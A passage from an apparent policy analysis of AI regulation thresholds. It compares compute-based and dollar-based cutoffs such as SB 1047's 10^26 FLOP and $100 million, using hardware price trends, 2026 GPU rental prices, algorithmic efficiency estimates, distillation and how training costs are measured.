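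Earlier estimates were lower. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, relied on work by Hobbhahn and colleagues, who found a doubling time of 2.5 years (about 32% growth a year) for graphics chips in general and 2.1 years (about 39%) for those used in machine learning. In May 2025 Epoch AI itself projected about 30% a year for the hardware used in the largest training runs. The estimates differ in method as well as date, so the rise from 30% to 49% is weak evidence that progress sped up. The 49% figure depends on which chips buyers chose as well as which were on sale, and it jumps when buyers move to a new generation.

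Hardware price-performance grew by only about 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, took over most spending. The H100's own price fell by only about 13% between 2023 and 2025, so nearly all the improvement came from replacing it. Measured in compute, a dollar threshold tied to purchase prices would have stayed almost still for 18 months and then risen very quickly.

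Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year. The interval reflects the scatter in 12 quarters of data, but those quarters include only one change of hardware generation, and the next could bring a larger or smaller gain. The series also uses the speeds on manufacturers' data sheets and the price of the chip without its server. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

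A larger worry is that the series ends in 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that early in 2026 contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading towards four or five times their level a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites guides that put an H100 at $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026, no cheaper than Epoch AI's figure for 2025, although the chip was about four years old. The 49% rate may therefore be too high for 2026.

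The rate is too low for legal purposes in one respect. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. The statutes count every operation equally, whatever its format, so switching to 8-bit numbers raises the legally relevant FLOP per dollar, on top of any yearly improvement in the chips.

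### The threshold over five years

The implied compute threshold follows from the starting price-performance and its growth:

Implied compute threshold after t years = dollar threshold × FLOP per dollar at the start × (yearly growth factor)^t

If FLOP per dollar grows by 45% a year, the growth factor is 1.45. If a $100 million threshold is never adjusted for inflation, the growth rate shouldn't be either. Removing the same inflation adjustment from both ends of Epoch AI's interval gives about 32% a year for slow growth and 62% for fast growth. The table starts from the worked example's 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which reflects 2024 prices.

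| Years after the start | Slow growth (32% a year) | Central (45%) | Fast growth (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^26 |
| 5, with the dollar figure rising with inflation | 3.3 × 10^26 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

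At the central rate, the implied threshold is more than six times as high after five years. The older doubling time of 2.1 years would have made it about five times as high.

Indexing the dollar figure to consumer prices, as SB 1047 would have done from 2026, loosens the threshold further. The figure then keeps its value in constant dollars, so the full 49% growth rate applies. Over five years, indexing raises the implied threshold by about 15%, much less than better chips do.

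The largest developers would stay above the threshold at any of these rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that frontier training compute grows five times a year and training costs grow 3.5 times a year. A developer that spent $139 million on its largest run in 2024 and matched that cost growth would spend about $1.7 billion two years later. As with an energy threshold, the exempted runs would belong to developers behind the frontier.

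### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

The table assumes smooth progress, but rents have changed unevenly. Chips were scarce in 2023 and early 2024. Supply then improved, and cloud companies competed on price to keep their machines in use. In 2024, Clark assumed a bulk price of $2.00 an hour for an H100, and Heim and Koessler assumed $1.80. By October 2025 the price on one-year contracts had reached a low of $1.70, according to SemiAnalysis, and most people in the industry expected H100 rents to drop much further as Blackwell chips arrived.

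Chip rental prices rose instead of falling. In early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. The next table lists prices per chip-hour from several sources, which don't measure the same thing.

| What was rented | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| H100 on one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 in October 2025 | $2.35 in March 2026 |
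| H100 (Silicon Data) | Just under $2 in January 2026 | Nearly $3 in August 2026 |
| H100 on demand from Nebius | $3.85 in September 2026 | $4.50 from 1 October 2026 |
| B200 on the spot market (Ornn) | $2.31 in early March 2026 | $4.95 about six weeks later |
| B200 (Silicon Data) | Just under $5 in January 2026 | $5.50 to $5.80 in August 2026 |
| B200 on demand from Nebius | $7.15 in September 2026 | $8.50 from 1 October 2026 |

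The companies Silicon Data and Ornn track chip rents. Silicon Data's figures come from 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, and Ornn's come from the investor and blogger Tunguz. The prices at Nebius, a cloud company, come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

Nearly everyone who tracks these rents found an increase in 2026, but they disagree about its size. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, calculated rises between January and October of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an improved H100 with more memory. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese sources who thought SemiAnalysis's estimate of an almost 40% rise on one-year contracts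 was too high. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which tracked the prices posted by 75 providers, found that the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

Early in the year, prices in two parts of the market moved in opposite directions. SemiAnalysis found that one-year contract prices rose from January to March, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the Ornn data, reports that rents mostly fell in the first quarter and recovered from April. Anyone applying a cost threshold at the end of March could have concluded that compute had become more expensive or cheaper that year, depending on which prices they used.

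SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to demand. More people were using image and video generators and AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Companies were also running more open-weight models, and AI developers had just raised large sums to spend on compute. On the supply side, some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new capacity because servers had become more expensive. Large AI developers renewed their old contracts, which kept H100s off the market. By spring, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

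This account fits the timing, though SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells data about them. The Russian report cautions that the published statistics don't show how much each cause contributed.

### When the dollar test would have taken over

SB 1047 covers only models that exceed both a compute threshold and a dollar threshold. The compute threshold determines which models are covered until a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP. After that, the dollar threshold determines coverage, and the amount of compute a model needs to be covered rises as hardware prices fall.

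At the worked example's 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, price-performance had to improve by 39% for the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run to fall to $100 million. Counting from the middle of 2024, this takes eight months at fast growth, 11 months at the central rate and 14 months at slow growth, so the cost should have reached $100 million during 2025. CNAS started from a different estimate, $155 million for a run of the same size in 2024. It assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, which brings the cost below $100 million around the middle of 2025.

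Rents did not follow either calculation. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million only if an H100 rents for less than $1.44 an hour. Rents on one-year contracts never fell that low. The next table gives the cost at the rents above. For the B200, the calculation uses 2.25 times the H100's speed, in line with Nvidia's published figures, and the same utilisation. On those assumptions, the cost drops below $100 million when a B200 rents for less than $3.24 an hour.

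| Chip and date | Rent per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2024 (worked example) | $2.00 | $139 million | Compute |
| H100, October 2025 | $1.70 | $118 million | Compute |
| H100, March 2026 | $2.35 | $163 million | Compute |
| H100, August 2026 | About $3.00 | About $208 million | Compute |
| B200, early March 2026 | $2.31 | $71 million | Dollar |
| B200, about six weeks later | $4.95 | $153 million | Compute |
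| B200, August 2026 | $5.50 to $5.80 | $170 million to $179 million | Compute |

At spot prices for B200s, the dollar test would have become the binding threshold by early March 2026 and stopped binding within about six weeks. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $86 million at the March price, and SB 1047 would not have covered the model. At the later price, the same run would have cost about $183 million, and the bill would have covered it. SB 1047 calculated cost using prices at the start of training, so coverage could have depended on the week in which the developer began.

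The actual swings under the bill might have been smaller, because it called for average market prices, and an average that included long contracts would have moved less than the spot market. The choice of prices would also have affected the level of the average. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $2.82 on the spot market and between $2.00 and $2.70 on one-year contracts. Privately negotiated contracts make up most rentals by value, so an official who looked only at posted prices would have missed them. A legislature could instead name a published index, such as the one described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines posted prices with surveys of contracts. The scope of the law would then depend partly on a private company's methods.

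The date of the switch also depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, the switch for an H100 comes at $2.88 an hour, so the dollar test was already the deciding one at the 2024 price of $2.00. At the August 2026 rental price, an 8-bit run of exactly 10^26 FLOP cost about $104 million, so the compute test would have been the deciding one again.

A rise in rents sets the dollar threshold back by a period that is easy to calculate:

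Delay in years = log(new rent ÷ old rent) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

At the central growth rate, a 50% rise in rents offsets about 13 months of the threshold's drift, and the doubling of B200 spot prices offset about two years. Comparing the two tables gives a similar result. After two years of growth at the central rate, a dollar should have bought about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. At Silicon Data's August 2026 rents, it bought about 5.7 × 10^17 on a B200 and 4.8 × 10^17 on an H100, both less than in the worked example for 2024. Part of the shortfall comes from comparing a bulk price with a market index that may include smaller customers, but only a very large bulk discount would close the gap.

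This doesn't refute the case against dollar thresholds, because rents should fall back towards the cost of owning newer chips if supply catches up with demand. Several years of delayed drift could then happen quickly. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis thought rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, but said several things could change its view, including how much capacity new Blackwell clusters would add that year. A legislator should expect a cost threshold to loosen over a decade, but should not rely on a table like the one above to show how far it has loosened in any particular year.

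Higher chip rents affect some dollar rules more than others. Under SB 1047, the effective threshold could never fall below 10^26 FLOP, however high rents went. A rule based on dollars alone, like Michigan's, has no such minimum. A developer that trains one model a year with 5 × 10^25 FLOP pays about $69 million if chips rent for $2 an hour and $104 million if they rent for $3. If a shortage raised rents by that much, the developer would come under the law for training the same model.

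### A compute threshold gets cheaper to reach

The same growth rates determine how much it costs to reach a fixed compute threshold. Five years after the worked example, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $35 million at slow growth, $22 million at the central rate and $12 million at fast growth. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth as much, or about $2.2 million at the central rate. CNAS projected a cost of $30 million, in 2022 dollars, for 10^26 FLOP in 2029. Rental prices in 2026 made such a run more expensive for a while, which delayed the point at which small developers could afford to reach the compute threshold.

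A company that can afford a run above the threshold may have no use for it, so how many models will pass the threshold is a separate question. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast has three scenarios for notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best at some task when they appear.

| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
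|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

The conservative scenario assumes that investment stalls once companies finish the clusters they are already building, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. Even then, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises sixfold in three years.

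Cheaper chips explain little of the growth in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, which comes mostly from higher spending. When Epoch AI varied each assumption in turn, hardware efficiency and the length of training runs hardly changed the number of models above that threshold. The total number of notable models and the way developers spread compute among them changed it a lot. In the median scenario, compute in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, with investment contributing a factor of about three and price-performance about 1.3.

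A dollar threshold would therefore also cover most of that growth. In the median scenario, more than 100 notable models pass 10^27 FLOP by 2030. At the central rate, $100 million would by then buy about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a rule requiring models to exceed both SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds would cover between 100 and 235 models. The cost test would spare some developers, exempting perhaps as many as half the models, but the regulator would still have far more to oversee than the handful of 2025. A cost threshold is unlikely to keep the list short unless investment stalls.

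The last column of the table shows the effect of a relative threshold. If the law covered only models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, it would cover about 11 new notable models in 2030 in the median scenario. Epoch AI finds that this number has grown by about 11% a year since 2010, though the historical trend is weak. The 11 models aren't directly comparable with the 235, because they are a single year's count and the 235 are a running total. Still, a relative threshold keeps the number of models added each year small. Its drawback, which Erben and colleagues had pointed out, is that one company's duties depend on another company's training run.

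### Checking the forecasts against the count

The forecast of about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 can be only partly checked. Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but the newest entries date from around the middle of 2025. It also names another 22 that it thinks were below that level but can't rule out. Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative. Eight others have no estimate. A count of two or more some months before the forecast date neither confirms nor contradicts the forecast.

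For 10^25 FLOP, the count of 33 to 55 is near the bottom of the 25 to 2,007 range that Erben and colleagues had projected for the year from August 2025. Part of that spread probably comes from what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts a model and the versions developers build on it as one, so V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, are a single entry. A regulator that counted every released version would get a longer list.

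The forecast's inputs are easier to check than its result. For the median scenario, Epoch AI assumed that frontier training compute would grow 4.6-fold a year and price-performance 30% a year. Its November 2026 dashboard puts those rates at fivefold and 49%. Both higher rates suggest somewhat more models than the median scenario predicted, although the compute figure is an average since 2020 and the price-performance figure does not cover 2026.

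The count is a poor measure of the burden on regulators and start-ups because it will miss more models as the frontier moves on. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Notable models could also become a minority of those above 10^26 FLOP once the largest runs are a hundred or a thousand times bigger, so the actual number of models above the threshold in 2030 may be well above the forecast.

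The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Reaching the list's threshold cost about $14 million in 2024, which many companies could afford. CNAS expected only a relatively small number of developers to be able to train a 10^26 FLOP model throughout the 2020s, provided the leading companies did not release theirs for anyone to download. That prediction and Epoch AI's projection of 235 models can both come true if a few rich companies each train many models. Most of the added work would then fall on the regulator and the largest developers, and the start-ups that cost thresholds are meant to protect would make up a small part of the total.

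## Whether any of the units still tracks what a model can do

A forecast of how many models will pass 10^26 FLOP does not establish whether those models will be the ones that worry a regulator. As algorithms improve, a compute threshold has to fall to keep marking the same capability. A fixed dollar threshold loses track of capability both because algorithms improve and because cheaper chips let the same money buy more FLOP.

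### Two rates that multiply

Call the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency a and the yearly improvement in price-performance h. If a is 2, a developer needs half as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. For a training run exactly at the threshold, effective compute then grows as follows:

Effective compute at a fixed compute threshold after t years = starting compute × a^t

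Effective compute at a fixed cost threshold after t years = starting compute × (a × h)^t

An energy threshold follows the second formula, with the yearly gain in energy efficiency in place of *h*. To hold capability constant, a legislature would have to divide its FLOP threshold by *a* each year, or its dollar threshold by *a* × *h*.

Epoch AI's data on chip sales give a value of about 1.45 for *h* up to the end of 2025. The value of *a* is much harder to estimate.

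### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient, to study whether AI research could start to speed itself up. The pooled estimate is a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli relies most on an estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the cost of running open-weight models that reach a given score on hard science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, that cost falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The rate in computer vision is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2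 to 6, also based on a 2024 study.

The last of the four, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is only about 1.09 a year. The researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They traced 72% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer's advantage also grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Tadepalli's low figure covers only the gains that do not depend on scale.

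If part of the measured progress came from making runs larger, a developer that stays at 10^26 FLOP will not keep getting that part, and the historical rate overstates how fast capability rises at a fixed threshold. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred million times below the threshold in the state laws, and they left out better data and later stages of training. In a follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed.

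Estimates that include better data and later training are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Published estimates for pre-training alone range from 1.1 to 300, including their error bars. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and concedes that an earlier paper of his wrongly treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time. Correcting that error could make the paper's growth rate up to nine times slower.

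MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest central estimate in this group. It tracks the models that reach an existing level of capability with the least compute so far, and combines the trends using subjective weights. The estimate is more useful to a regulator worried about imitators than to one worried about the first model to reach a new level.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks this more directly by comparing models from different dates that used nearly the same training compute. The gain in capability between such models is very close to the gain that a fixed compute threshold lets through. Capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year on the paper's scale, but individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

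A model's danger doesn't depend on whether its developer used a new algorithm or better data, so a legislator needs the broad definition of a. Unfortunately, the evidence is weakest for that definition.

### Three years at a fixed threshold

The table applies three values of a, with h at 1.45, to thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million.

| Value of a | Effective compute at the FLOP line after three years | Effective compute at the dollar line after three years | FLOP line that would hold capability constant | Dollar line that would hold capability constant |
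|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 4 times as much | 12 times | 2.4 × 10^25 | $8 million |
| 2.5 (Tadepalli) | 16 times | 48 times | 6.4 × 10^24 | $2.1 million |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 1,000 times | 3,000 times | 10^23 | $33,000 |

In every row, the dollar threshold drifts three times as far as the compute threshold, because 1.45³ is about 3. An energy threshold would drift about 2.4 times as far as the compute threshold if machines become 34% more efficient each year. A legislature that switches from dollars to operations removes the dollar threshold's extra drift, but that is the smaller and better-measured part of the problem. The uncertainty about *a* matters far more, since the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 250.

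It may not remove even that much over a short period. At August 2026 rents, a dollar bought somewhat fewer operations than in the 2024 worked example, so h was slightly below 1. Over those two years, a dollar threshold based on market rents would have tracked capability a little better than a compute threshold.

A law that targets the leading models of the day is less affected by progress that all developers share. If everyone's methods improve equally, the models with the most compute are still the most capable, and a regulator can adjust the threshold. Ranking models by compute no longer reliably ranks them by capability when one developer gets much more out of each operation than its rivals.

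### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the same disclosure that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

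The LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* had guessed about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on how many operations a 300-megawatt cluster could perform in three months. Anthropic's statement is compatible with that guess because "most" allows for exceptions. But the statement does show that a frontier model no longer needs to pass 10^26 FLOP.

The state laws require reports only on models above 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic could release a frontier model below that threshold without reporting on it. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no obligations under these laws, however capable the models were.

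McCandlish used the disclosure to support the threshold of 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic has proposed since June. He expects this lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, although he does not know their figures. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could cover a rival's weaker model and miss a stronger Claude. He also said that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the rules because they relied on training compute alone. He expects capability to rise faster as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, which would make past values of a too low for the years ahead.

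Anthropic has an interest in how Congress sets the threshold, but developers normally keep these figures from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a drawback. The best evidence for compute thresholds is the close link between compute and performance that Mertens and colleagues found at the frontier. The disclosure qualifies that evidence too, because their data end in March 2025.

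### Reasoning training

After pre-training, developers now put language models through large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers. The model learns to work through a problem in steps before it replies. In a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on hard science questions and 50% on difficult mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks performance would have barely changed if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for further pre-training.

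Kaplan published figures that suggest the same conclusion. They compare each model's pre-training loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

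GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers accept a common limit on pre-training loss. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A compute threshold can fail in the same way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out months earlier.

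In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi interprets OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. That would mean nearly all of the progress between them came from later training. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

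The EU and US state laws count the operations used in reasoning training. When Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers published their post in 2025, compute for this stage was growing tenfold every three to five months. A stage that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute and grows at that pace catches up within half a year, and from then on it noticeably affects the total. But an operation in one stage may add much more capability than an operation in another, and the total does not reflect this difference. A statute could weight the stages differently, but researchers do not yet understand them well enough to choose the weights.

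### Distillation

Distilling a large model into a smaller one can save a developer nearly all of the compute used to train the original. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capability and took about 3% of the compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. Regulators usually count only the operations used to train the smaller model, although the larger model's training largely determines what the smaller one can learn.

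In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh supposes that a trillion tokens of output would be enough to copy a frontier model, though he says he has no idea whether that is right. At $25 per million tokens, a small company would pay $25 million for the output. By the six-times rule, training a student model of 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $833,000 at the worked example's prices. The compute is about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold, and the training cost is well below even the $5 million minimum in Michigan's bill. The student would normally start from an existing base model, whose compute might count too. But a test limited to training compute could easily leave out the $25 million, because it is a payment for a service.

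Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises a similar problem. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training the model. According to Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, the EU AI Act counts operations used to generate such data, while the 2023 US executive order did not.

Distillation requires a teacher model that has already been trained, and a threshold may well have covered that training run. The technique therefore does more to help later developers escape a threshold than to let a new capability emerge unnoticed.

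### Computation at the time of use

Users can also improve a finished model's results by letting it think for longer, try a task repeatedly, or use tools such as a web browser. The joint post gives the example of Claude Code, software that makes a Claude model a much stronger programming assistant without further training. No threshold on a training run, in any unit, can account for what users will do later.

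Heavy use is also quickly getting cheaper. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. They counted the cost of all the text a model generated to reach its answer, not just the price per token. In their best-known example, a question on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

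Costs fell by 39–43% a quarter for the games and 50–52% for mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by an average of 66% a quarter, but two years later the decline had slowed to 32% a quarter. Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models for these particular tests and that three years of data can't support an exact figure.

The figure of 13 is a poor substitute for a × h in the formula above, although dividing it by 1.45 gives 9, close to Ho's guess for a. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* points out that the estimate covers the cost of using models, not of training them. These costs can diverge, because a developer can train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run. Prices also include the seller's profit, which competition can reduce without any technical advance. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains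 priceless* adds that the cost of training frontier models has kept rising in the meantime.

The 13-fold figure does apply to what people can do with a model that is already below the threshold. If a task takes $13,000 of computation today, the same result would cost about $1,000 a year later. More people could then afford to use a cheap model to its full capability.

### The forecast of $1 million by 2028

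*Certified Safe*, a 2024 paper on requiring regulatory approval for frontier AI, forecast that the training cost of matching the capability of a model at the compute threshold would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. Spread evenly over four years, this is a 3.5-fold fall each year, almost the same as the fall of about 3.6-fold (2.5 × 1.45) implied by the middle row of the table above.

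By that schedule, the cost should have reached about $12 million in the second half of 2026. Hardware has not helped, because a dollar bought about a fifth fewer operations on a rented B200 in August 2026 than on an H100 in 2024. To meet the schedule, better methods alone would have had to reduce the compute requirement almost fourfold a year. That is faster than Tadepalli's pooled estimate, under which the cost would still be around $30 million. It matches a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If Ho's guess of tenfold is right, methods have improved more than fast enough to meet the schedule.

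Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, offers a rough early check on the forecast. One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs* reports that, according to Anthropic, the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. It scores 140 for capability in Kaplan's figures, three points above GPT-4.5, the much larger pre-trained model that OpenAI released the same month. The forecast's schedule allowed about $65 million at that date. If GPT-4.5 is a fair stand-in for a threshold-sized model built with 2024 methods, costs were falling at least as fast as predicted. But the comparison is loose because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute.

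The forecast looks plausible but is still unconfirmed. The cost has yet to fall from about $12 million to $1 million, and high rental prices make that harder. A distilled model might reach $1 million first, if the figure excludes the cost of its teacher model.

### Do the largest runs still come first?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of these points and still argue that cheap models mostly repeat what expensive ones did earlier. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers list the weaknesses of compute as a measure but still expect frontier capabilities to arise "at the top of compute spend". If they are right, a threshold would let regulators examine each new capability when it first appears, even if it missed the cheap models that repeat it later.

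There is decent evidence that compute still tracks what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was about as capable as the closed models had been six or seven months earlier. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview exceeded the earlier trend in 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* named larger training compute as a likely cause, although Anthropic credited human research and gave few details. Pre-training has also started to improve again, and TheZvi describes a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The pause in 2025 may have been temporary, because Transformer reports that OpenAI lacked the chips for a much larger run and had found cheaper ways to improve its models.

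The reply is stronger for a developer's total spending than for any one training run. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that developing a leading model now takes billions of dollars, and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $170 million to $210 million at August 2026 rental prices. If Anthropic reached the frontier with smaller runs than that, much of the money must have gone to other things, including experiments, data and staff. New capabilities may still come from the developers that spend the most, even if they don't come from the largest training runs.

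A head start of six or seven months is useful only if regulators act within it. They could test a new model for dangerous abilities and warn the people responsible for defences before weaker developers catch up. If they do, a threshold that covers the first model but not its imitators still does some good. It does much less if an unusually efficient developer builds the first such model below the threshold, as McCandlish's disclosure suggests can happen.

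### Lowering the threshold

Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold, but this would bring in more developers, including smaller ones. A threshold that kept pace with Tadepalli's estimate would fall from 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. That is below the EU's threshold, which about a dozen developers had already reached by mid-2025. At Ho's rate, it would fall to 10^23 FLOP in the same period. At the worked example's prices, a run of that size costs about $139,000, which many university departments could afford.

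Lowering the threshold to keep covering a fixed capability also achieves less each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Once anyone can download a model with a given capability, requiring a safety plan from the next developer to train one from scratch protects hardly anybody. The case for lowering the threshold is therefore strongest near the frontier, where a single reduction to 10^25 FLOP would cover new, efficient models and still apply to few companies.

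## How training cost is measured and how it can be understated

A dollar threshold requires a cost for each training run, but few frontier developers pay a single visible price for one. They own chips, rent them under private contracts or get them from a business partner. SB 1047 used market prices, which were meant to make those differences irrelevant. Its final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the developer to reasonably assess its compute cost based on the "average market prices of cloud compute" when training began. Michigan's HB 4668 and the federal AI Kill Switch Act also rely on cloud prices, so the gaps in this wording still matter.

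### What the wording leaves open

Cloud companies' advertised prices differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) stood at $2.74 per chip-hour. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different data, but a developer could defend either as an average market price. On the worked example's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours with 8-bit numbers, which would cost $95 million at the lower price and $123 million at the higher one.

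The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version legislators passed before the later amendments, defined training cost more clearly and specifically than California did, using "average published market prices" in the United States. Published prices are usually higher than the ones large customers negotiate, so the definition isn't especially generous, although *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, called it "as clear and generous as one could hope".

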